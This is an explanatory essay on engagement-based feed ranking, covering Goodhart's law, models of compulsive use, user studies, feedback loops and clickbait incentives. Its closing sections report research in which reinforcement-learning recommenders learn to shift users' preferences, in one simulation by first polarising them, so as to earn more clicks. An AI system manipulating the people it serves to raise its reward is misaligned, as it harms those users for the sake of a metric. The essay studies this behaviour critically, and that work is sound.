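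The leak describes only one moment, so it can't show what happened when TikTok changed its target, but one likely effect is visible from outside. TikTok's public documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal. If a user would probably watch 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 18 seconds of a one-minute clip, ranking by viewing time would favour the longer clip, but ranking by the share completed would favour the shorter one. Narayanan suggests that the reward for completion may be why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it lifted its length limit.

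### Goodhart's law

All three cases involve Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something valuable can stop doing so once people try to raise the measure. In a feed, this can happen in two ways.

Selection alone can fill the top of a feed with quarrels, even when most comments are friendly. Suppose a network has 100 posts. Ninety get 5 friendly comments each, and ten start quarrels and get 40 hostile comments each. Of the 850 comments, 450 are friendly, so a researcher could truthfully report that most comments are a good sign. A feed that ranks by number of comments still puts all ten quarrels at the top. In 2017, Facebook surveyed people about what comments meant to them in the feed of that time, before the ranking began to favour posts that attracted comments. An internal analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, fits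 this explanation: users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2% with the widest reach than if it was an average post.

People also change what they post to suit what the feed measures. Video makers on YouTube wrote misleading titles when the ranking rewarded clicks, and tried to game watch time by changing the length of their videos. Facebook users posted comments consisting of a single full stop, each of which counted as much as 15 likes until the company excluded them in 2020. BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to publish worse material. Once enough posters adapt, an engineer who restores the old ranking will be applying it to a different set of posts than before.

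Targeting actions that take more effort helps only partly. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop thought that long comments and follows were better signs than likes of whether people would keep using an app. But angry people also write long comments, and may come back the next day to see the replies.

Some measures are still better than others. YouTube reported that use of the site kept increasing after it stopped optimising for clicks. Switching to watch time also removed the reward for putting a misleading thumbnail on a video that viewers abandon within seconds. Survey ratings are harder to raise by accident, but a model has to predict most of them. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

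### What the companies say now

YouTube states its recommendation goals most explicitly. On a help page from early 2026, it says it aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a senior director there, said in 2025 that the company wanted to know how viewers felt about their time as well as what they did, according to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*. Clicks and watch time still count, but YouTube hasn't said how much.

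Meta tells users that Instagram orders posts by what they will find most valuable and relevant. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had produced "higher quality and more relevant content", which had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter. YouTube had likewise linked longer viewing to happier viewers in 2012, before it decided that it needed surveys. Meta (2026) listed daily users, 3.64 billion of them, first among its operating results. The same release covers a settlement over teenagers' mental health. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that under the settlement Meta also agreed to measures that limit how much children and teenagers use its apps.

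TikTok's engineers judged the retrieval model X-Rec by engagement in their 2026 report on it. X has given the most exact account of its labels and weights, but outsiders can't tell from it which company metric X's managers look at when an A/B test ends.

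## Why more engagement can leave users worse off

When YouTube made watch time its target in 2012, it assumed that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how this assumption can fail, even on a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy.

In one example, a party guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

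### A user with two selves

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, cares how the whole session turns out and decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

The user goes through the feed one item at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

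- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes, such as sleeping.

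A session has two parts. In the first, system 2 still wants more. If q is 0.9, system 2 has a one-in-ten chance of having had enough after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) = 10 items on average. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the user gains (v − W)/(1 − q) on average over this part.

After that, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. If p is 0.5, half of all sessions end at once, a quarter run on for one more item, an eighth for two, and so on, for an average of one extra item. The general formula for this average is p/(1 − p). The extra items are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives:

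expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the session's net value to system 2. If that value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens as p rises, with q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| p | Items system 2 wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
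| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | No visit | 0 |

As a platform makes its feed more compulsive, sessions grow longer until they are worth nothing to the user. If the platform goes any further, the user quits altogether. Its data would show engagement rising steadily and then dropping to zero without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

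### What session length can't show

Suppose the platform tests a new ranking and the average session grows from 10 items to 14. If the new feed is more compulsive, with p up from 0 to 0.8, the value of a session has fallen from 5 to 1. But if the new feed has better posts that hold system 2's interest for longer, with q up from 0.9 to about 0.93 and p still at 0, the value has risen to 7. An A/B test that measures only session length would give the same result for both feeds.

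The platform in the model aims to maximise users' utility, but it chooses the worse feed because it can observe only engagement and mistakes that for utility. A charity that offered a browser plug-in to reorder people's feeds would make the same mistake if it had only the same data. Selling advertisements gives a real company another reason to lengthen sessions, but removing that reason would not stop it from mistaking engagement for utility.

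Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when p is zero and the user chooses every item deliberately. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need one short video, but a feed could offer a long series that gets to the point slowly. If q rises to 0.95 while v falls to 1.1, the session doubles to 20 items and its value drops from 5 to 2.

In other cases, engagement and utility rise together. If p is zero and the platform raises q or v without lowering the other, users who stay longer are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

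Many real changes probably have mixed effects. A funnier video, for example, may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Suppose v goes up by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. Starting from the first row of the table, utility rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items. Making the feed more compulsive therefore benefits the user until p reaches 0.5, but a platform that maximises session length will go far past that point.

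A platform can treat longer sessions combined with fewer visitors as a sign that its feed has become more compulsive. A person with something slightly better to do, so that W is 1.1, gains 4 from a session when p is 0 but loses 0.4 when p is 0.8. At the higher p, this person stops visiting, while the user in the table stays for 14 items. Facebook's long test without quality safeguards may be an example of this pattern.

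The model simplifies by treating items as independent draws from one fixed pool, whereas a real feed adapts to what the user has just watched. It also keeps preferences fixed, so users never form habits. Finally, it assumes that people know how much a visit will be worth, so they never open an app they should expect to regret. If real users underestimate how long they will stay, they could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

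### How much use comes from self-control problems

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied both habits and misjudged use in a 2020 experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

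To test whether the apps were habit-forming, researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, apparently because using the apps less had made people want them less.

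To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not lift it immediately. Someone who is happy with their use has no reason to want such a limit, and participants were not paid to set one, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People without the tool underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use.

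The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment and is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved. The difference is due to habit. Overuse today increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow, so removing self-control problems for good would reduce use more than 12 weeks of limits did. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to costs, though most of the alternatives Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger effects.

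Participants vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The two-selves model can explain how both could be true. In the p = 0.8 row of the table, the 4 unwanted items out of 14 (29%) cancel most of the session's value. But if the wanted items were worth 3 each instead of 1.5, the same overuse would reduce the session's value only from 20 to 16.

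The 31% may not apply to today's feeds. The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before the boom in short videos, and did not include TikTok or anyone under 18. It included web browsers, which people use for much more than social media. The participants were volunteers, although reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help.

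The experiment also measured use of whole apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking, or from engagement as the target. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to restrict their future use from those that are simply entertaining. Both increase the time people spend, and the brief calls for more research to tell them apart. Asking users about individual posts comes closer to testing engagement as the target. In the Twitter audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen.

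### Users who would prefer the platform not to exist

Someone with perfect self-control can also use an app that makes them worse off, if staying away while everyone else uses it would be even worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this with American college students in 2023. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

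The researchers asked each student how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks in three situations. In the first, everyone else kept using it. In the second, all participating students at the same university had also been asked to give it up for payment. In the third, the student decided for the whole group, including themselves, and the others would receive just enough to make up for their loss. The payments were set up so that students did best by answering honestly. The table shows the average answers.

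| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student gives up the app | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The others have also been asked to give it up | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student decides for everyone | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have everyone's accounts deactivated. They call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they would rather did not exist.

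Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, but a change in W, the value of time spent offline, can represent it. Suppose the time it takes to view one item was worth 2 offline when friends still met in person, and is worth 1 now that they are all online. If each item is worth 1.5 (v), ten items are worth 15. The same time offline is now worth 10, but used to be worth 20. Opening the app is the right choice, but the user is still worse off than before the app existed. An A/B test would miss this loss because it compares two versions of an app that everyone's friends already use.

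The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users mentioned. Addiction came up in 33% of the TikTok answers and 11% of the Instagram ones. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that also concludes that platforms can keep users without addicting them, if being off the network is worse than being on it.

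To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, Bursztyn and colleagues asked students the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, these students wanted to keep the apps for everyone, so neither the wording of the questions nor a general dislike of technology is likely to explain the whole result.

A more serious problem is that the participants probably valued the apps less than those who refused to take part. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join a study that might involve giving up their account. However, 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

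The group deactivation never happened because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers did not manage anywhere. Instagram participants had estimated a 45% chance of success on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay. But what people say about a group deactivation they have not experienced is weaker evidence than how they behave during one. Experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook or Instagram found small average gains in well-being, but the participants' friends stayed on the platform.

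The result for TikTok also depends on the question. While 60% of its users would have paid for everyone at their university to take a four-week break from it, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for the break and 57% said they would prefer a world without the app. Many TikTok users may want a temporary break with their classmates but still want the app to exist.

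*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that regulators should pay particular attention to features that make it worse to be without an account. A company can use such features to increase demand without improving its product, and the additional use would look like success in its engagement figures.

### What it takes to steer a feed

Users can also respond by trying to train the feed. Shirali (2025) extends the two-selves idea in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* to study how much this requires of them. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation and, if it does, system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses the person's past choices to infer what kind of user they are.

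Suppose someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract them. If they play the singer whenever the app suggests it, they listen for longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time won't switch to calm music. To change this, they have to refuse the singer often enough that suggesting calm music produces more listening on average. If they play the singer for twice as long as calm music each time they accept, they have to refuse the singer more than half the time.

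Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Let r(b) be the reward from the content the user really wants and r(a) the smaller reward from the tempting content. When most other users' behaviour favours the tempting content, Shirali proves that steering pays only for a user who looks ahead further than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

recommendations. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the threshold is 5. Refusing one song costs 8, and each later recommendation is better by 2, so the user needs four of them to break even. If the singer is worth 9.5, the threshold rises to 20. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting content is nearly as good as what the user wants. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept the tempting content every time, and the algorithm has in effect trained them.

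A button that takes a little effort to press can reduce this burden. Users can press it to show the algorithm that they don't want more of this content, instead of refusing it every time. In the example, if pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort and the singer still holds the user twice as long, the threshold drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. If pressing it took no effort, the threshold would drop to 3.

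These results are about idealised users and algorithms. Shirali assumes that people know how rewarding each kind of content is for them, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and chooses its best response. On a real feed such as X, which has a "not interested" button, the model has to learn from data what pressing the button means, and a user may have to press it many times before the recommendations change.

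## How viewers' and posters' responses feed back into training

Every response to a feed, including a press of "not interested", becomes training data for the model that selects the next posts. People can respond only to posts the feed has shown them, so this feedback loop provides no data on how they would respond to others.

### Why a rarely shown category stays rare

Suppose a user would watch 30% of pottery videos and 20% of football clips. The system has shown them 1,000 football clips, of which they watched 200, so its estimate of 20% is accurate. It has shown them only ten pottery videos, of which they watched one. Someone with a 30% chance of watching each video will watch at most one out of ten about 15% of the time. The system now estimates 10% for pottery and ranks football higher. If it ranks strictly by its estimates, it shows no more pottery and so gets no new data to correct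 the error, while every football clip it shows makes the football estimate more certain.

If the model instead overestimates how much the user likes pottery, it shows more pottery, and the estimate soon falls as the user skips it. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates. This distortion is a form of exposure bias, in which the data reflect what the system showed as well as what people like.

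Real systems reduce the problem by learning from similar users and by exploring, which means showing some items mainly to find out how people respond. X, for example, boosts posts by little-known authors. Exploration usually lowers engagement at first, because many of the trial items do worse than the ones they replace.

### When interests change too

In the pottery example, the user's tastes stay fixed and only the estimate of them is wrong. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when seeing an item also changes a person's interest in it.

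In their simulation, each item has an interest score, where 0 gives a 50% chance of a click and 1 gives 73%. A click raises the score by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. If the step is 0.01, an item that starts at 1 reaches about 1.56 on average after 100 showings, and its chance of a click rises to 83%. An item that starts at −1 falls just as fast.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they can move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that a person's interest in an item shown endlessly will degenerate if interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. If people tire of an item as they see more of it, their interest can settle at a stable level.

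The simulated user saw 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that was given the user's exact current interests, and always showed the favourites, changed those interests faster than two recommenders that had to learn them from clicks. More accurate predictions therefore sped up the drift in interests. Every recommender except one that chose items at random soon narrowed the feed to five items. Random selection changed interests most slowly, but they still drifted, so in this theory the ranking controls the speed of the drift and is not its only cause.

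A little random exploration made the perfectly informed recommender change users' interests faster, because it found items that people grew attached to more quickly. Larger amounts slowed the drift again. The best remedy was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so that the system never had to show any one item endlessly.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence of a feedback loop in a working feed. It reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users and where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day. The study examined a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep.

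From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the sleep reminders' scores for these users. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in the user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted video. The other 90%, the control group, got the ordinary ranking, which could still show them a reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

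The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but during the campaign week the treatment group's use was 14.75% higher than the control group's between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% higher overall. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. If the whole late-night difference came from people who saw one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks, though this difference was close to the smallest the sample could detect.

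The reminders may have worked as intended on users who had not been on the app late at night in the week before the experiment. Their late-night use fell by about 2%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

### Did the reminders retrain the system?

Luo and colleagues argue that the ranking system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and related material. The reminders prompted responses that the system would not otherwise have collected, and it changed its later recommendations to match those responses.

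Their explanation resembles the pottery example but adds a penalty for changing the ranking, so the platform ignores small signs of error. They call the range of errors it ignores the "inaction zone". Suppose a feed with 30% celebrity videos would serve a user best, but the system estimates the best share at 10% and changes the feed only if that estimate moves by more than 5 percentage points. The system normally shows few celebrity videos, so it gets weak evidence that moves the estimate only a fifth of the way, to 14%, and the feed stays the same. If responses during the campaign move the estimate halfway, to 20%, the system updates the feed, and the change remains after the boost ends.

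The main evidence is that the mix of recommended videos changed across 38 categories. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.9%. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of cars and books fell. The gains tended to be larger in categories that the system had often shown to fans of celebrity content before the experiment. Use of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

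Luo and colleagues considered several other explanations. If the reminders had only persuaded people to stay up, or attracted attention because they were new, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. A more serious possibility is that the videos advertised the celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from the share of recommendations that users played. That share rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content, whereas advertising should have raised it most in related categories. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They could not rule out that the celebrities made people like the whole platform more, though the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

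Habit is harder to dismiss. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment showed that a few weeks of lower use can reduce later use, so a week of late nights could increase it. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns and would not change the mix of categories. But people may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, and the comparison of categories covers whole days, so more viewing at night could have shifted the mix by itself.

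The share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Retraining fits the overall pattern well, but the researchers inferred it from the feed and could not directly observe how inaccurate the model's predictions of users' tastes had been.

Luo and colleagues interpret this as the system discovering real demand and giving people a feed that suited them better. Their evidence is that people watched more, so "demand" here means revealed preference. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the new feed could have offered videos that the reflective self valued, or videos that the impulsive self found harder to stop watching. Luo and colleagues did not measure well-being and leave open which of these happened.

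### What likes teach people who post

Viewers' responses also reach posters as likes, shares and new followers. The ranking affects how much of this feedback a poster gets, because it determines how many people see each post.

Feedback affects how soon people post again. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts to test whether people learn from likes much as animals learn from food. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of posting using data from 2,696 Twitter users. A mixture of reward learning and habit fitted the data best. Users tended to post again sooner when a post got more likes than their recent ones. The most frequent posters relied more on habit.

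Feedback may also affect what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. If the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled on one day, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. If the feedback doubled every day, someone who writes 40 outraged tweets a month would write about one more.

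These data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, even though the analysis controlled for how much people tweeted, their follower counts and how outraged they had been the previous week. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 participants. In the first, participants chose between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one 30 times. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. This shows that people can learn what to post from the likes they get, but the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, and not everyone on a real platform cares about them.

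People also learned from what others had posted. Before choosing, some participants scrolled through a feed in which 75% of the tweets expressed outrage. On their first choice, they picked the outraged tweet about five times as often as the neutral one. Participants who had seen only neutral tweets tended to pick the neutral one. A feed that favours outrage could therefore encourage it in two ways, by giving angry posts a larger audience and by making anger look normal. Readers may also overestimate other people's outrage, which would make it seem even more normal. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues found that people reading tweets thought the writers were more outraged than the writers reported being.

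None of these studies changed a real platform's ranking, so the effect of ranking on posters is inferred from its effect on feedback and the effect of feedback on posts. The political parties that told Facebook they had changed their posts to suit its algorithm described the same process, but as a deliberate strategy.

### Clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when everyone who posts adapts to the ranking. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put into it. Both increase engagement, but clickbait does so with less effort. Users value quality and dislike clickbait, and they ignore any post worth less than zero to them. From the posts a user would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement. Creators want to be shown but also to save effort.

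In a simple version, q is a post's quality and g is its amount of clickbait:

engagement = q + g

value to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance of clickbait, α is the value of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is always below 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. The table compares three posts when t and α are both 1.

| Post | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Value to the user |
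|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no clickbait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clickbait only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful, with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The post that users value most gets the least engagement. The third post wins because its quality makes users accept more clickbait in it. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are alike and adding clickbait takes effort, higher-quality posts contain at least as much clickbait as lower-quality ones.

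If adding clickbait takes no effort and users are alike, engagement-based ranking leads creators to add it until every post is worth nothing to the user. If the platform instead picked posts at random from those that users would accept, creators would have no reason to add clickbait or quality, and each post would be worth α, or 1 in this example. Engagement-based ranking therefore leaves these users worse off than random selection does. When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either method can leave them better off.

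Quality can fall when clickbait takes more effort to produce. Suppose a creator is willing to spend 1 unit of effort. If clickbait takes no effort, the creator spends the whole unit on quality, so quality is 1 and the post can carry 2 units of clickbait. If clickbait takes half as much effort as quality, the creator still needs it to compete and has only enough effort left for a quality of a third. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula could improve quality, because creators would waste less effort on working out how to game it. This would apply to X's published weights, but the result assumes that users are alike. With many different types of user, quality can be very low even when clickbait takes no effort.

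Engagement-based ranking by definition maximises engagement for any fixed set of posts, but it can fail to do so when creators adapt to it. If users differ enough in their tolerance of clickbait, each creator aims at a small group and invests little in quality. Ranking by quality can then produce more total engagement, though it can't if users are alike.

Immorlica and colleagues compared the model with real posts from the Twitter survey by Milli, Carroll and colleagues. They used the poster's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. This is a weak test because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the two would rise together even if angry posts were no better than others.

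The model also assumes that users can judge a post before opening it. Real clickbait works largely because they can't.

### What small experiments miss

An experiment that changes only a few users' feeds leaves the supply of posts almost unchanged. Suppose an outraged post gets 200 likes under engagement-based ranking but only 100, the same as a calm post, under another method. If 1% of its readers switch to the other method, the outraged post still gets about 199 likes, so its author has nearly as much reason as before to write another.

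In the clickbait model, a small test can miss the whole effect of a ranking change. When adding clickbait takes no effort and users are alike, every available post is worth zero to them. If a platform showed 1% of users a random selection of posts, it would find no difference in how much they valued their feeds. If it switched everyone, creators would stop adding clickbait and the value of a post would rise from 0 to 1. A small test can also show a change in the wrong direction. When users differ enough, ranking by quality lowers engagement in a test on existing posts but could raise it once creators adapt.

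Training creates a similar problem because the ranking model learns partly from data pooled across users, so responses in the treatment group can change what the control group sees. Luo and colleagues expect this to have reduced the difference between their two groups, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds. Only 10% of the platform's users were in the treatment group, so the effect on the others was probably limited. Changes can also outlast the test, for example when users keep following accounts they found through a ranked feed.

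To measure how posters adapt, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, then wait long enough for people to change what they write. This is hard for outsiders to do, as Bursztyn and colleagues found when they failed to recruit enough students for a group deactivation. A platform could switch an entire country to a different ranking, but it would have fewer groups to compare and would have to run the test longer than a usual launch test.

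## When a ranking system gains by changing its users

A feed can change what its users want, and some of those changes raise the number that engineers train the ranking system to increase. Whether training favours the posts that cause these changes depends largely on the system's horizon, which is how far ahead training counts the consequences of a recommendation.

### Counting one response or many

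A myopic system counts only the user's next response. X's ranking formula is myopic because it scores a post by what the user will probably do with that post. If a misleading headline gets a click today but puts the reader off the app tomorrow, the headline's score doesn't fall.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the total reward from a sequence of actions. A number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count:

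total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, the system is myopic and counts only the first reward. If γ is 0.9, a click ten recommendations from now counts about 35% as much as a click now.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe a feed system they developed at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Its reward combines clicks, how far the user scrolls, and a constant divided by the time until the user's next visit, so a user who returns after twelve hours adds twice as much to that last part as one who returns after a day. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) also uses reinforcement learning to bring users back.

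Training a ranking system on a longer horizon can help users, because a misleading headline gets less credit if it makes them less likely to return. But this training also credits a recommendation with any later engagement it causes, including engagement that comes from a change in the user's tastes.

### A toy example

In this illustrative case, a user clicks on 30% of varied posts but at first clicks on 20% of posts about one narrow theme. After seeing five posts on that theme, the user develops a taste for it and clicks on 60% of the rest.

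| Feed of 20 posts | Clicks on the first 5 | Clicks on the next 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One narrow theme | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A myopic system compares the immediate chance of a click, 30% for varied posts and 20% for narrow ones, and shows varied posts every time. A long-horizon system can learn that showing narrow posts loses half a click early on but gains 4.5 clicks later. With these numbers, the narrow feed has the higher discounted total once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.76. Because the reward counts clicks, and changing the user's taste is one way to get more of them, the system can learn to do so even though no one specified that as a goal.

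A myopic system can reach the same point by accident. If it shows this user five narrow posts while exploring, the click rate rises and the system starts to rank the theme first. However, myopic training gives those five posts no credit for the later clicks, so the system does not learn to show such posts in order to produce them.

The total of 10 clicks doesn't show whether the change was bad for the user, because the theme could be birdwatching or rumours about a local minority.

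### User tampering

A reinforcement learning system chooses its actions according to a "state", a description of the current situation. In a feed, this is usually a record of the user's recent behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that such a record leaves out the preferences behind the behaviour. In their example, the students Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

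If users' hidden preferences are part of the situation, recommendations can change them. A system can then earn reward by showing people what they already like, or by changing what they like and earning more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second strategy user tampering. They say a system exploits user tampering if some recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. In that world, the system in the toy example would show varied posts throughout, so its narrow feed counts as exploitation.

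They tested the idea on five simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left- or right-wing user received an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

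The system learned a three-stage strategy. Over about the first quarter of the articles, it identified the user's side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't usefully change. It did use it on four users it had not been trained on.

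A rough calculation shows why this could increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If those articles raise the user to the ceiling, the system gains about 5.3 clicks over the last 15 articles.

A much cruder system earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept settling on the polarising strategy when another was about as good. But the random stage also showed people some articles from the opposing side, so part of the cruder system's reward may have come from the same effect.

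### Incentives that training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether making a system myopic removes its incentive to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. On a feed, it can happen because users' interests change or because some kinds of user leave. A system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away people who are hard to predict. Some shifts of this kind are welcome, such as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns about.

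Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and capacity, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. An incentive to drive away unpredictable users can be present but hidden, because myopic training ignores how a recommendation affects who comes back.

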